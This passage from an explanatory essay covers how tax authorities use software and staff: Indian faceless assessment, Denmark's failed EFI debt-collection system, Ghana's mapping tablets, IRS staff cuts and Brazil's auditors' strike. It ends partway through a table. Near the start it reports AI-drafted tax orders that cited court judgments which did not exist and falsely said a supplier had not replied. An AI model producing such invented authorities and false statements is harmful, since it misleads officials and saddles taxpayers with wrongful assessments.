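Software assigns the cases and carries the messages, but officials still read the documents and decide. This makes bribes harder to arrange, because neither side knows whom to approach. Officials also lose some of the kind of information that helped Dakar's field staff with cheap buildings. An officer a thousand kilometres away can't see that a supposedly idle workshop is full of customers, and a shopkeeper may explain cash takings better in person than in an uploaded document. In the early years, Indian courts set aside many faceless orders because officers had not given the taxpayer a proper chance to be heard.

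Since officers and taxpayers communicate in writing, a language model could draft both the questions and the final order, but it may invent legal authorities. In *KMG Wires v National Faceless Assessment Centre*, decided in October 2025, the Bombay High Court set aside an order that had assessed a company's income at about 279 million rupees, when the company had declared about 31 million. The order relied on three court judgments that did not exist. It also stated that a supplier had not answered an inquiry, although the supplier had replied with documents.

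The court warned officials not to rely blindly on results from AI, and sent the case back for a new decision after a hearing. Checking whether a judgment exists takes minutes, so the software's mistake mattered less than the officers' failure to check it. The false statement about the supplier is more worrying in some ways, because someone has to compare the order with the file to discover that kind of error, and searching a database of judgments won't reveal it.

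Appeal bodies can make the same mistake. In December 2024, the Bengaluru bench of India's income tax tribunal ruled against Buckeye Trust, a family trust, citing judgments that did not exist. The tribunal soon withdrew the order. If officials and judges both rely on unchecked AI, an appeal offers much less protection against a false assessment.

Even an accurate method may not be enough to defend a tax bill. Knebelmann and colleagues mention a 2020 decision by Spain's Supreme Court that allows an individual inspection to override a formula-based value. A formula that is right on average can still overvalue a house with a collapsing roof, and the owner of that house will appeal.

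### Would the AI models of 2026 do better?

Both Senegalese experiments used fairly simple statistics, and current AI models can do far more. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025.

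A freelance client supplies the material and wants the work to succeed, whereas an audited firm may hide its records and give misleading answers. A tax authority also needs to know which of its decisions are wrong before it sends them out. A model that did 41% of audits as well as a professional could save a great deal of work if staff could quickly tell which 41%, but very little if they had to repeat each audit to find out.

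Tests on tax itself have mostly measured narrower skills. *TaxCalcBench*, a 2025 test by the American tax software company Column Tax, gave models all the information they needed to calculate simplified personal tax returns. The best models of the time got fewer than a third of the returns right, often because they misread tax tables or misjudged who qualified for a deduction. Those models are now well out of date, and a current one could run ordinary tax software, which has done such calculations reliably for decades. A better test of auditing would give a model the original files from finished audits, including some in which the taxpayer had lied, and compare its findings with what the auditors proved.

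The newest language models will probably change the questioning of records more than any other part of an audit. Much of an audit is reading ledgers, contracts and bank statements and asking about whatever doesn't fit. A language model could have requested receipts from every Ecuadorian company that added "Other Administrative Costs", read the replies and asked about anything missing. This might make audits cheap enough to extend to small firms that auditors rarely reach. It would also produce results for firms that no inspector would have chosen, which could help with the selective labels problem if the tax authority picked some of them at random.

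But taxpayers can use the same models. A firm could use one to write a convincing contract, a year of emails and a final report for consulting work that nobody did. The tax authority's model might spot inconsistencies, but if the documents agree with one another, the authority needs evidence that the firm didn't create, such as a bank record or the testimony of the supposed consultant.

More capable models are less likely to change the Senegalese result on choosing audits, because the main obstacle there seems to have been missing information. A better model can detect that a restaurant buys too much rice for the sales it reports, but it can't visit at lunchtime and count the tables, as an inspector can.

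## Can software force people to pay?

Most property owners in Dakar didn't pay the tax they were billed for. A tax authority that knows what someone owes still has to collect it. Software can deduct it directly if the state is about to pay the debtor a refund. Otherwise, another organisation has to obey an order to hand over the money, or someone has to visit the debtor.

### From a reminder to an arrest

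The table lists the usual ways to force payment, starting with those that need the fewest people. The last column gives the common legal requirements, which vary between countries.

| Means | What software can do | Who must act | What the law commonly requires of a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Find the overdue bill, write the notice and send it | The debtor | Nothing |
| Offset against a refund | Subtract the debt before paying the refund | Nobody outside the tax authority | A review if the debtor objects |
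| Bank account freeze or debit | Send the order to the debtor's banks | The banks | A decision by a tax official or a judge |
| Loss of the right to issue invoices | Reject the firm's invoices | Nobody, but customers must care whether an invoice is valid | A decision on the firm's explanation |
| Travel ban | Put the debtor's name on a list | Border or passport officers | A decision by an official or a judge |
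| Seizure of goods | List known property and fill in the forms | Bailiffs, and police if the debtor resists | A formal order and a record of what the bailiffs took |
| Search | Suggest where to look | Investigators and police | Usually a judge's warrant |
| Arrest | Identify suspects and assemble records | Police, prosecutors and judges | Evidence of a crime and a prompt court hearing |

Tax authorities extensively use offsets and collection through banks and employers, according to OECD's *Tax Administration 2024* (2024). Most lack or seldom use many of the harsher powers, such as closing a business or restricting travel. However, more than 75% frequently require firms to have a certificate of good standing on tax before bidding for government contracts. An authority can withhold a certificate at almost no cost, but this only pressures firms that want the contracts.

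Even a notice can bring in money. Türkiye's tax authority sent about 7.3 million text messages in 2024, including monthly reminders to people who were five days late. The OECD reports that about five days after a reminder, the ratio of tax collected to tax due had risen by an average of 13% for VAT and 15% for stamp tax. Some of these people would have paid a few days late anyway, so the reminders probably caused only part of the rise.

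Japan's tax authority uses AI to predict whether a phone call, a letter or a visit will work best on each debtor, and when the debtor is likely to answer the phone. The response rate rose by 8.6 percentage points. Officials still have to make the visits. People who want to pay but are short of money may not need an official. British taxpayers have set up more than 22,500 instalment plans online, worth over £190 million.

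### Taking money from a bank account

A debtor who knows that the state is about to empty an account can move the money first. But if the state gives no warning, someone wrongly targeted may discover the mistake only when their card stops working. Aw, Crowley and colleagues (2025), in a legal note for the IMF, say the law should stop taxpayers from moving themselves or their assets out of reach while giving them adequate safeguards. Brazil and Russia combine these aims in different ways.

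In Brazil, a judge has to order the freeze, using Sisbajud, an electronic system that replaced an older one in 2020. Suppose a furniture maker owes R$10,000 in tax and has R$8,000 in one bank and R$15,000 in another.

1. The government takes the maker to court, and the maker has five days to pay or offer security.
2. If the maker does neither, the government can ask for a freeze. The judge enters the maker's tax number and the amount, without warning the maker.
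3. Sisbajud passes the order to the banks. The first freezes R$8,000 and the second R$10,000, because neither knows what the other has found.
4. The judge has 24 hours after the banks reply to release the extra R$8,000.
5. The maker then has five days to show that the law protects the money, as it generally protects wages.
6. If the maker can't, the judge orders the bank to transfer the R$10,000 to an account that the court controls.

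If the accounts are empty, the judge can have the system repeat the order for up to 30 days and catch money as it arrives. Even so, tax debts in Brazil are slow to collect. In the early 2020s, about a third of all cases pending in the country's courts were tax enforcement cases. In many of these, the court couldn't find the debtor or anything to seize.

In Russia, the tax authority can take money from a firm's account without going to court. It first sends the firm a formal demand, and if the firm doesn't pay by the deadline, it sends the bank an electronic order. The bank normally has until the end of the next business day to transfer any roubles in the account. The authority can also suspend most payments out of the account, including when a firm is late with a return. If the accounts don't hold enough, the authority can turn to the firm's other property, which bailiffs have to find.

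The Russian method saves a judge's time, but a firm may have to challenge a mistake after the money has left its account. Both methods depend on banks obeying the order.

### Stopping a firm from issuing invoices

A firm that can't issue valid invoices soon loses its business customers, who need them to claim VAT credits. A tax authority that runs the invoice platform can therefore put a lot of pressure on a firm without freezing or seizing its money.

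India can press firms to pay by suspending their GST registration. Under rules adopted in December 2020, the tax authority suspends a firm's registration when a comparison of returns reveals serious discrepancies, and only then asks for an explanation. The firm has 30 days to reply, and in the meantime it may not charge GST or issue tax invoices. An officer reads the reply and either restores or cancels the registration. India also blocks firms that have missed two returns in a row from creating e-way bills, which they need to send out large consignments lawfully.

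Suspending firms before reviewing their replies can stop an invoice mill from selling more false credits. But an honest firm with a bookkeeping error may lose customers while it waits for an officer to read its reply. A suspended shop that sells to households for cash can carry on much as before, unless an inspector visits.

China can block individual invoices, including those from firms linked to others that officials have already caught, according to China Briefing. This could stop a fraudster who registers a new company, but it could also harm a firm that once bought from a supplier officials have caught.

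### Police, searches and prosecutions

China's tax authority says fraudsters obtained more than 10 billion yuan in VAT refunds on exports in 2025. It works with the police, customs and banks to look for exports that never happened, comparing customs declarations, transport records, payments and invoices. Software can find a shipment that appears in the invoices but not in the transport records. The police can then question the driver, search the office and arrest the organisers, who might otherwise set up another company.

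Chinese tax officials can also ask border officers to stop someone who owes tax, or the head of a company that does, from leaving the country until they pay or offer security. This works best on people who travel abroad, and it relies on a border officer to turn them back.

Software can do most of the paperwork when a tax authority seizes goods. The OECD reports that Belgium's system shows staff an overview of what a debtor owns and fills in the forms for seizing it. To seize a van, for example, someone still has to find it, check that it belongs to the debtor, drive it away and sell it.

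Better data hasn't led to more prosecutions. According to the OECD, the 30 authorities that investigate tax crime and supplied figures for every year referred 41,081 cases for prosecution in 2018, 23,523 in 2022 and 27,106 in 2023. The pandemic may explain part of the fall, but almost three-quarters of the countries in a separate comparison of 23 referred fewer cases in 2023 than in 2014, although tax authorities had far more data by then. Investigators have to prove that a person meant to cheat, and a mismatch between two databases is rarely enough to prove that.

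### How Denmark's automatic debt collector failed

In 2005 the Danish government decided to put one authority, SKAT, in charge of collecting 490 types of public debt, including unpaid tax and fines. The new computer system was called EFI, from the Danish for "a common collection system". Accenture's *Overlay Report* (2015), a review the consulting firm wrote for the tax ministry, describes the aim as full automation of debt collection, with very little manual work.

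EFI estimated how much each debtor could afford to pay. It could then subtract the debt from a refund, have an employer deduct it from wages, or impose an instalment plan. A linked system, DMI, kept the debt records.

SKAT launched the first part in September 2013 with about 1,000 errors, and had not significantly reduced that number two years later. The developers had concentrated on what Accenture calls "the simple path", where the data is correct and nothing unusual happens, so EFI could process only very simple cases. Nobody had written a complete description of what the system was supposed to do, so nobody could test it properly from beginning to end.

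SKAT knew before the launch that old records with wrong expiry dates would enter the new system, according to *Report on SKAT's management of arrears* (2014) by the national auditor, Rigsrevisionen. The system was meant to save labour, but in September 2014 SKAT moved 80% of its collection resources to fixing the problems, equivalent to nearly 1,000 of its 1,200 full-time collection staff.

EFI also had legal problems. In 2005 Denmark's parliamentary ombudsman asked how the planned system would comply with administrative law. The ombudsman's *Overholdelse af forvaltningsretlige krav i forbindelse med udviklingen af SKATs IT-system, EFI* (2014) records that the answer took almost nine years, by which time part of EFI was running.

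The government's lawyers examined parts of the system in the summer of 2015. In Kammeradvokaten's *Rapport om legalitetsanalyse af EFI-delsystemfunktionaliteter, Lønindeholdelse, Tvungne Betalingsordninger, og Betalingsevneberegning Budget* (2015), they concluded that some of its collection was unlawful:

- Danish public debts expire after a set time unless the authority takes certain steps. By the system's own records, 3.9% of its claims had expired, or more than a million of the 30 million that Accenture counted. EFI subtracted expired debts from people's refunds without any check.
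- EFI imposed instalment plans without first giving debtors a chance to comment. This made all of the plans invalid in principle.
- In some cases, EFI took more from wages than it had told the debtor it would, or kept taking money after the debtor had paid in full.
- If a debtor sent in a household budget to show that the payments were too high, collection stopped until an official dealt with it. About 4,000 budgets were waiting, some of them for more than a year.

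The lawyers also found that SKAT had no overall picture of which decisions the system was making. SKAT suspended all automated collection that September, according to DKNyt's *Rapport*, and Accenture advised the ministry to replace EFI.

A government that ignored the law could have kept collecting expired debts and skipping the hearings, but it would still have had the technical faults. For example, the database contained claims with no debtor attached, which no government could collect.

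The unpaid debt rose by 19.3 billion kroner in the year to June 2016, to about 91.7 billion, according to Rychla (2016), *Danes owe the state over 90 billion kroner on unpaid tax and fines*. The Local's *Tax authority woes leave Danish state out of pocket by billions* (2019) put it at 117 billion by 2019. Per Nikolaj Buch, an economics professor, said this insulted the sense of justice of people who pay. On Levi's theory, it could also make them less willing to pay. Some of the growth would have happened without EFI's failure, since old debts gather interest and some debtors have no money.

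Denmark responded in 2016 with a plan that included 7 billion kroner in extra spending and about 2,000 more employees, according to Accounting Today's *Historic Tax Fraud Rocks Denmark as Loss Estimates Keep Growing*. Not all of this was meant to repair debt collection, because the plan also followed the discovery that foreign claimants had obtained 12.3 billion kroner in dividend tax refunds. Denmark also developed a replacement system, PSRM, for about 1.3 billion kroner, according to a budget document from Folketinget, the Danish parliament.

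PSRM can deduct debts from wages and tax rebates, as EFI did. In The Local's *Denmark uses new method to collect debt from public* (2023), the director of Gældsstyrelsen, the new debt collection agency, credited recent progress to both the system and the agency's "many skilled workers". The agency collected 15.3 billion kroner in 2024, up from about 11 billion in 2019 after adjusting for economic growth, according to its *15,3 milliarder kr. inddrevet i 2024* (2025). Automatic deductions can therefore work when the records are good enough.

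More than ten years after EFI was shut down, Denmark's debt collection agency still can't collect part of what people owe, because the data is poor or the debts may not be legally valid, according to the tax administration's annual report (Skatteforvaltningen, *Årsrapport 2025*, 2026). The agency also reviewed payments from EFI's two years of operation to find people who had paid debts that might have expired (Gældsstyrelsen, *In case of debt collection errors*). About 500,000 residents owed 108 billion kroner in June 2025 (Gældsstyrelsen, 2026). The number of debtors has fallen by almost a quarter since 2022, mainly because of new powers to write off very small debts, according to Gældsstyrelsen's *Knap 100.000 færre skyldnere har gæld til det offentlige*.

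### Tax collectors with tablets in Ghana

EFI could at least reach people through their employers, but in much of Ghana, property tax collectors struggle to find the house. *Technology and Tax Capacity* (Dzansi, Jensen and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of all 216 of the country's local governments, which found that only 27% of properties in the average district had a number on a named street. One tax bill gave the address as "Opposite Presec School". The average district delivered 43% of its bills, and 30% of the owners who received one paid.

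In 2021 the researchers ran an experiment in Madina, a fairly affluent municipality. Each of its 56 collectors received about 145 bills and had six weeks to deliver them and collect the money. A random half also got a tablet with a map that showed the collector's position and the property's. It gave no directions and no information about who was likely to pay.

The collectors with tablets delivered 27% more bills than the other group and collected 103% more tax, or about 60% more per bill delivered. They spent less time looking for houses, so they could visit owners more often and talk to them for longer. They learned who had money and who was willing to pay, and concentrated on those people. In Dzansi and colleagues' model of how collectors use their time, the tablet raises collections by 77%, but by only 46% if collectors don't change how they divide their time.

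Owners didn't come to think the government was better at enforcement, and if anything, bribes rose. The most credible threat against an owner who refused to pay was a court summons, but only 22% of Ghana's local governments had taken any defaulter to court in the previous year. Collectors, who earned an 8% commission on what they brought in, mostly had to persuade people to pay.

The gain was still 96% after subtracting the running costs of the tablets, but this leaves out the cost of building the digital map. The study covered only 56 collectors in one municipality, so the effect could be quite different elsewhere.

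Local knowledge also mattered in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Dzansi and colleagues cite an experiment there by Balan and colleagues (2022), which randomly assigned state agents or local chiefs to collect property tax in different neighbourhoods of a large city. The chiefs raised the share of owners who paid by 3.2 percentage points and revenue by 44%, although they also took more bribes. State agents also collected more when they consulted the chiefs before setting out, which suggests that the chiefs did better largely because they knew which households would pay.

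### What can a government take from a distance?

A government can remotely take bank deposits, wages, refunds, shares that a broker holds, and money that a delivery app owes its drivers. In each case, an organisation with a computer system controls the money or shares and can send them to the state instead of the debtor.

Houses and cars are harder to turn into revenue. An official or a program can block a sale in the land or vehicle register until the owner settles the debt, but an owner who doesn't want to sell can keep living in the house or driving the car. To collect the money, the state may need someone to evict the family or find the car, and it needs a buyer.

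Someone has to go in person to seize cash, jewellery, machinery and stock. An exchange can hand over cryptocurrency it holds for a customer, but if the owner keeps the password at home, the state has to find the password or make the owner reveal it. If a debtor has put a flat in a brother's name, a court may have to decide who really owns it.

A government usually needs another government's help to collect from a debtor who lives abroad, which can be slow and expensive. Belgium and the Netherlands therefore try letters first, according to the OECD. The country that is owed the tax sends one, and if the debtor doesn't respond within 30 days, the tax authority where the debtor lives sends another. The first country makes a formal request for help only if both letters fail.

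The money a government can most easily take remotely belongs mostly to employees and established firms, whose tax is already the easiest to collect. If the government relied on remote collection alone, people with something to hide would have more reason to keep their wealth in cash, in goods or in someone else's name.

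## What happens to revenue when tax officials leave?

Most tax reaches the state without an official asking for it. Employers send in the tax on wages every month, and most firms pay their VAT on time. A tax authority that loses many of its staff may therefore see little change in total revenue at first. The losses begin where officials had been finding hidden income or checking refund claims, and they spread if other taxpayers notice that nobody is checking.

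### How much do audits bring in?

Audits in 48 countries led to extra tax bills worth 3.0% of collections in 2023, down from 4.0% in 2018, according to the OECD. In the 40 countries that reported success rates, about six in ten audits changed the amount of tax owed. The next table shows the yield for each tax, using groups of 18 to 26 countries with figures for both 2014 and 2023.

| Tax | Extra bills from audits, 2014 (% of that tax collected) | 2023 (%) |
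|---|---|---|
| Corporate income tax | 12.2 | 5.5 |
| VAT | 6.5 | 2.4 |
| Personal income tax | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| Tax withheld by employers | 0.7 | 1.2 |

Audits add most to corporate income tax, where a lot depends on judgement, and least to the tax that employers withhold. The OECD suggests that audit yields fell partly because firms and individuals know how much data the authorities now hold, and so cheat less. But yields would also fall if auditors were missing more underpaid tax, and the averages fit both explanations.

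The 3% overstates what audits bring in directly, because taxpayers overturn some of these bills on appeal and never pay others. However, it leaves out the tax that people pay because they fear an audit. Suppose a builder hides 20,000 of income every year until an auditor catches one year of it. If the builder then declares everything for the next five years, the state receives tax on another 100,000, all of which appears in the statistics as voluntary payment. So does any extra tax the builder's brother-in-law pays because he heard about the audit and wants to avoid one.

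William Boning and colleagues measured how audits affect what people pay afterward in *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution* (2023). Because the IRS audits some returns at random, they could compare audited taxpayers' later payments with those of similar taxpayers who weren't audited. The extra tax in later years came to at least three times what the audits had raised at the time. A dollar spent on in-person audits brought in $2.17 directly, on average. For people in the top tenth of incomes, it brought in more than $12 once later payments are counted. The study doesn't measure the effect on people who only hear about an audit, so audits probably deter more evasion than these figures include.

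If the same ratio held everywhere, audits that directly produce 3% of collections would account for about 12% in the long run. This is a rough guess, since the ratio comes from American individuals and the 3% includes companies and unpaid bills. But a long-lasting effect would explain how a government could cut its auditors and not notice the lost revenue for a year or two, because people audited earlier would still be paying more.

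### The cuts at the IRS

In 2022, Congress gave the IRS extra money, partly to audit rich people and large businesses. The agency's audit and collection staff grew from 20,098 to 27,217 in the year to September 2024. The Trump administration then began cutting the agency, and the number of these staff had fallen to 17,517 by January 2026, according to Journal of Accountancy's *IRS enforcement activity fell despite record tax collections, TIGTA says*.

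The IRS lost 31,273 people, or about 30% of its workforce, in the year to January 2026, according to the *Snapshot Report* (2026) by its inspector general, TIGTA. They included a third of the revenue agents, who carry out audits. More than 21,000 people took offers that let them resign but typically stay on full pay until the end of September 2025, so the government saved little on their salaries in that fiscal year.

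The figures below come from a later TIGTA report, which Taxgirl's *IRS Enforcement Revenue Fell To $93.8 Billion In 2025* (2026) covers in detail. The IRS's fiscal year ends in September.

| | Fiscal 2023 | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit and collection staff at the end of the year | 20,098 | 27,217 | 19,612 |
| All tax collected ($ trillion) | 4.7 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| Enforcement revenue ($ billion) | 86.1 | 98.7 | 93.8 |
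| Part of this from collecting known debts ($ billion) | 69.8 | 82.1 | 81.8 |
| Part of this from audits ($ billion) | 7.1 | 10.0 | 6.5 |

The IRS collected a record amount of tax in the year it lost these staff, but most of the increase had nothing to do with tax officials. The total rose by about $210 billion, more than forty times the fall in enforcement revenue. Individual income tax rose by $232 billion and business income tax fell by about $79 billion, according to *IRS Tax Revenue Surged to Record High in FY 2025* (Bramwell, 2026). Wages, profits, share prices and changes in tax law can all change revenue by amounts this large. Inflation also makes records easier to set. Collections grew by 13.2% over two years, but by only about 7% after adjusting for prices.

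### Why did debt collection hold up?

During and after the pandemic, the IRS paused several kinds of automated letters, including bills for overdue tax and warnings that it was about to seize money or property. It restarted many of them in February 2024, and revenue from automated notices rose by nearly 12% that fiscal year. The Automated Collection System, a unit that pursues overdue tax by letter and phone, collected $12.7 billion with 4,828 employees in fiscal 2024 and $14.1 billion with 2,857 employees the next year.

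TIGTA warns against reading the figures as evidence that each employee became nearly twice as productive. It counted staff at the end of each year, so the figures leave out people who worked for much of fiscal 2025 and then left. The restarted letters also brought in money with little work by the remaining staff. Some of that money probably came from a backlog of debts that had built up during the pause, which the IRS can collect only once.

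Letters work best when the IRS already knows about a debt, and such debts are a small part of the tax it is missing. The agency estimates that Americans failed to pay $696 billion of their 2022 tax on time. They reported $94 billion of this on their returns but didn't pay it. People who filed no return owed another $63 billion. The remaining $539 billion was tax left off filed returns, and the IRS needs audits or better data to find it.

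### Why did audit revenue fall?

Audit revenue fell by 35% in fiscal 2025, but the cuts may not be the only reason. The previous year had been unusually good, with audit revenue 41% higher than in 2023. In 2025, the IRS had almost as many audit and collection staff as in 2023, and audit revenue was only about 8% lower. Audits can take years, so much of the revenue in both years came from cases that auditors had opened long before.

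The number of new audits is a better guide to what will happen next. The IRS opened over 120,000 fewer audits in 2025 than in 2024, according to Reuters' *Tax enforcement weakened after Trump job cuts, IRS data shows*. The division that deals with small businesses and the self-employed stopped opening audits from March until the end of the fiscal year, because its managers didn't know how many staff they would have. Audits of people with incomes above $400,000 fell by 27%.

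New audits of partnerships fell even more, from 6,709 in fiscal 2023 to 1,589 in fiscal 2025. But most of that drop came in fiscal 2024, when the IRS was still hiring. TIGTA also blames a reorganisation and training delays, so hiring more staff doesn't necessarily increase audits straight away.

The remaining auditors also seem to have relied more on letters. In fiscal 2025, auditors proposed $19.1 billion of extra tax through field audits, in which they usually meet the taxpayer and examine the books, down from $24.1 billion two years earlier. The extra tax proposed through audits by correspondence rose from $6 billion to $7.7 billion in fiscal 2025. Letters are cheaper and easier to automate, but they suit simple questions, such as whether a taxpayer has a receipt for a deduction.

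Natasha Sarin, a Yale law professor who advised the Treasury under Janet Yellen, argues in Michigan Public's *The IRS slashed its staff* that cutting the IRS loses more money than it saves. Boning and colleagues' results support this as a long-run prediction, especially for audits of rich people, and are much stronger evidence for it than one year of falling audit revenue.

The early signs from fiscal 2026 are mixed. The IRS collected about $5.6 trillion, nearly 5% more than the year before, according to Newsroom America's *IRS Reports Record $5.6 Trillion in Collections and Faster Refunds* (2026). Treasury officials told Reuters that enforcement revenue rose by 12% in the first five months, but the agency's October statement on the full year gave no enforcement figure. The extra money from Congress for enforcement ran out in December 2025, and the IRS expected its enforcement spending to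 fall from $7.2 billion to $5.1 billion in fiscal 2026.

It will take longer to find out whether Americans have become less honest about their taxes. The IRS learns about unreported income mainly from finished audits, so its estimates run several years behind. It also delayed the update due in autumn 2025. According to the Tax Policy Center's *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*, that delay will make it harder to judge the effect of the staff cuts.

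### The 2026 filing season

After the cuts, the IRS also had to process returns with fewer people while applying more than 100 changes to the tax code. Its technology department had lost 2,497 people, or 29% of its staff, and the IRS had moved another 1,143 technology employees to a different part of the agency.

The system worked for most people. The IRS processed about 98% of the 177 million returns it received, the same share as the year before, according to GAO's *2026 Filing Season* (2026). Most Americans file electronically, and the computer systems for electronic returns needed little help.

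The IRS had more trouble with paper returns. It told GAO that staff losses had delayed programming updates, so some systems that process these returns weren't available when the filing season opened. The technology department finished critical updates only in mid-February, about three weeks late. The IRS sent about half of the paper returns to outside firms for scanning, but an individual paper return still took a month to process on average, about twice as long as in 2025.

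The IRS started hiring again in August 2025, seven months after the cuts began. It had approval for about 5,400 workers to answer letters and process returns. Chen (2026) reports in *The Trump administration's IRS cuts undermined filing season performance* that by 1 January the agency had hired 66% of the staff it wanted for letters but just 3% of those it wanted for returns. In late February, well into the filing season, it obtained special authority to hire 8,000 people quickly. It also offered jobs back to 1,262 people who had taken resignation deals, and 422 had returned by January.

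An agency that loses people quickly can't easily replace them with whoever is available. The IRS filled some of the gaps by moving 1,173 employees from other departments into taxpayer services against their will. More than half held senior grades and kept their pay while doing work usually given to much more junior staff. Hundreds of the reassigned employees failed their first certification exams.

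Automation handled simple cases better than difficult ones. Voicebots took more calls than the year before but resolved only 17% of them, according to the Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Review of the 2026 Filing Season*. The number of returns and letters needing manual work grew by about 17%. Victims of identity theft waited an average of 600 days for the IRS to close their cases, a problem that predated the cuts.

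None of this did much visible damage to revenue, because by the time Americans file their returns, employers have already sent in most of the tax on their wages. A slow filing season mainly hurts people who are waiting for refunds. Delays in the systems that take in payments would cost the government more.

By November 2026, the IRS's headcount was in line with its historical levels. But TIGTA found that the cuts had happened rapidly and that many experienced employees had left, according to *IRS workforce issues prominent among watchdog's FY27 priorities* (Heckman, 2026). Hiring can restore headcount much faster than new employees can learn to audit a large partnership.

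### The auditors' strike in Brazil

Brazil's federal tax auditors went on strike in late November 2024. The government collected record revenue that year and again the following January. A member of Congress asked the tax authority whether the strike was costing the government money.

The authority's tax research centre replied in Receita Federal's *Nota Cetad/Copan nº 035* (2025), in the fifth month of the strike, that it had not estimated the strike's effect on revenue and was not working on an estimate. It explained that economic activity, the timing of payments and the authority's work all affect revenue, and that their effects are hard to separate. Most tax comes from people and firms that pay on time without any contact with an auditor.

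According to the note, auditors matter mainly because taxpayers think they might get caught. This belief doesn't disappear on the first day of a strike, so the centre expected the strike to hurt revenue in the medium and long term, and more so the longer it lasted. This fits Pomeranz's experiment in Chile, where a warning letter raised VAT payments for more than a year. The two officials who signed the note were auditors and had some stake in the claim that the strike would eventually hurt revenue, but they also admitted that most revenue came in without them.

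Brazil's record tax revenues are weak evidence that it could do without auditors. The auditors' strike covered only the last five weeks of 2024, and the government had recently restored federal taxes on fuel and begun to tax rich people's closed investment funds more heavily. Both changes would have raised revenue whether or not the auditors were at work.

The strike did delay some revenue. Firms that dispute a tax bill can settle by paying part of it, but they need officials to negotiate with. Appeals also slowed, because half the members of the federal tax appeals council come from the tax authority. The government may collect much of this money later, so it is better to count it as delayed than lost.

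The note also lists the review of tax credit claims among the tasks that the strike affected directly. A Brazilian firm that believes it has overpaid can subtract the amount from its next tax payment before an official has approved the claim. If a firm owes R$100,000 and claims a false credit of R$40,000, it pays R$60,000 immediately, and the government loses R$40,000 unless an auditor rejects the claim within five years.

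The strike delayed parcels and cargo at the border. Importers generally pay their taxes when they register a shipment, before customs officers release it, so they may already have paid the tax on a container stuck in port. But factories waiting for parts produce and sell less, so they later pay less tax, and importers may put off new orders.

A strike is also an imperfect test of what would happen if officials left for good. Brazilian auditors can usually review the past five years, so a firm that cheated during the strike could still be caught after it ended. Taxpayers would have had much less reason to wait before cheating if they believed the government had dismissed all its auditors and would never replace them.

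### Denmark's dividend refunds

Denmark's tax staff cuts went on long enough for some of their harmful effects to appear. When the government merged its national and local tax offices into SKAT in 2005, it expected systems such as EFI to do more of the work. Over the next decade, SKAT lost more than a third of its staff.

Among the tasks left to a handful of people was the refund of dividend tax to foreign investors. The procedure was simple:

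1. A Danish company pays a dividend of 100 kroner on a shareholder's shares. It withholds 27 kroner in tax and sends this to SKAT.
2. If the shareholder is a foreign pension fund that a tax treaty exempts, the fund asks SKAT for the 27 kroner back.
3. The fund, or an agent, sends documents showing that it owned the shares and received the dividend.
4. SKAT checks the documents and pays.

Between 2012 and 2015, foreign claimants obtained more than 12 billion kroner in tax refunds with documents for shares they did not own. SKAT could not reliably check claims against a record of who held the shares on the day of the dividend. In many cases no company had withheld any tax for the claimant, so SKAT paid out money it had never received.

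SKAT's internal auditors had warned about weak controls on these refunds in 2010 and 2013. The total SKAT paid out then grew several times over, and it stopped the payments only in August 2015, after outside tip-offs, including one from Britain.

It is hard to say how much the staff cuts contributed to this. A larger team with the same documents and no ownership records might have approved the same claims. But experienced staff with more time could have asked why refunds were growing so quickly, or followed up the internal auditors' warnings. Poor data made the fraud possible, and the cuts probably made it easier to miss.

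Even a fraud of this size was hard to see in total revenue, because the loss averaged less than half a percent of Danish tax revenue over the period and tax on wages continued to arrive as usual. Refunds are a large target in other countries too. The IRS paid about $670 billion in refunds, credits and other payments in fiscal 2026, according to GAO's *Financial Audit*. The agency says it also protected about $38 billion from people using stolen identities to claim refunds. If officials leave and the refund software keeps running, fraudsters may find a gap in it before the remaining staff do.

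### How much tax would still arrive?

A rough calculation can show how much revenue depends on enforcement. Divide the tax that people owe into channels, according to how much the authority can see. Let s be a channel's share of all tax owed, and let c be its compliance rate, the share of that tax which people report without an audit. Then:

revenue as a share of tax owed = s₁c₁ + s₂c₂ + s₃c₃ + s₄c₄

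The compliance rates come mostly from the IRS, whose most recent detailed measurements cover 2014 to 2016. People misreported 1% of income when a third party reported it and withheld tax, 6% when a third party reported it but did not withhold tax, and 55% when there was little or no third-party reporting, as with many sole traders. The calculation assumes companies report 90% of the tax they owe.

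Bramwell's figures imply that individual income tax made up about 55% of collections in fiscal 2025 and business income tax about 9%. Most of the rest was payroll tax for Social Security and Medicare, which employers send in. We assume that employers and other payers withhold two-thirds of individual income tax.

The Congressional Research Service (2023) puts understated tax on income with little or no reporting at an average of $126 billion a year for 2014 to 2016. If this was 55% of the tax due, people owed about $230 billion a year on such income, or 7% of the roughly $3.3 trillion in total tax that Americans owed. The shares in the table are based on tax owed, which includes the evaded tax that collections leave out.

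| Channel in the United States | Share of tax owed, s (%) | Compliance rate, c (%) | Tax received per 100 owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld income tax and payroll taxes | 69 | 99 | 68.3 |
| Income that others report without withholding | 15 | 94 | 14.1 |
| Income with little or no reporting | 7 | 45 | 3.2 |
| Business income tax | 9 | 90 | 8.1 |
| Total | 100 | | 93.7 |

The result of about 94% is too high even for today's IRS, because the table leaves out people who file no return, false deductions, and tax that people report but don't pay. With these included, Americans pay about 85% of their tax voluntarily and on time, according to the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *IRS Estimates a $606 Billion Tax Gap for 2022*. Enforcement and late payments raise this to about 87%. So if everyone else behaved as they do now, the IRS could lose all its enforcement staff and still collect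 about 98% of its present revenue.

But the 98% is an upper bound, because people would not behave exactly as they do now. The IRS measured these compliance rates when it had auditors and debt collectors. A sole trader who reports 45% of their income when there is some risk of an audit might report far less when there is none. The figure would also be lower if the software stopped working or someone found a way to claim false refunds on a large scale.

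Suppose instead that people stop paying tax on income with little or no reporting, and that payments in the second and fourth channels fall by half. Revenue in the table then drops from 93.7 to about 79, a loss of 15%. This would be a serious problem for any government, but it could still pay most of its bills.

The same calculation gives a worse result for a country with a large informal economy. The numbers in the next table are invented, but they reflect conditions common in poorer countries, where employers withhold a smaller share of the tax and much of the trade is in cash.

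| Channel in a country with a large informal economy | Share of tax owed, s (%) | Compliance rate, c (%) | Tax received per 100 owed |
|---|---|---|---|
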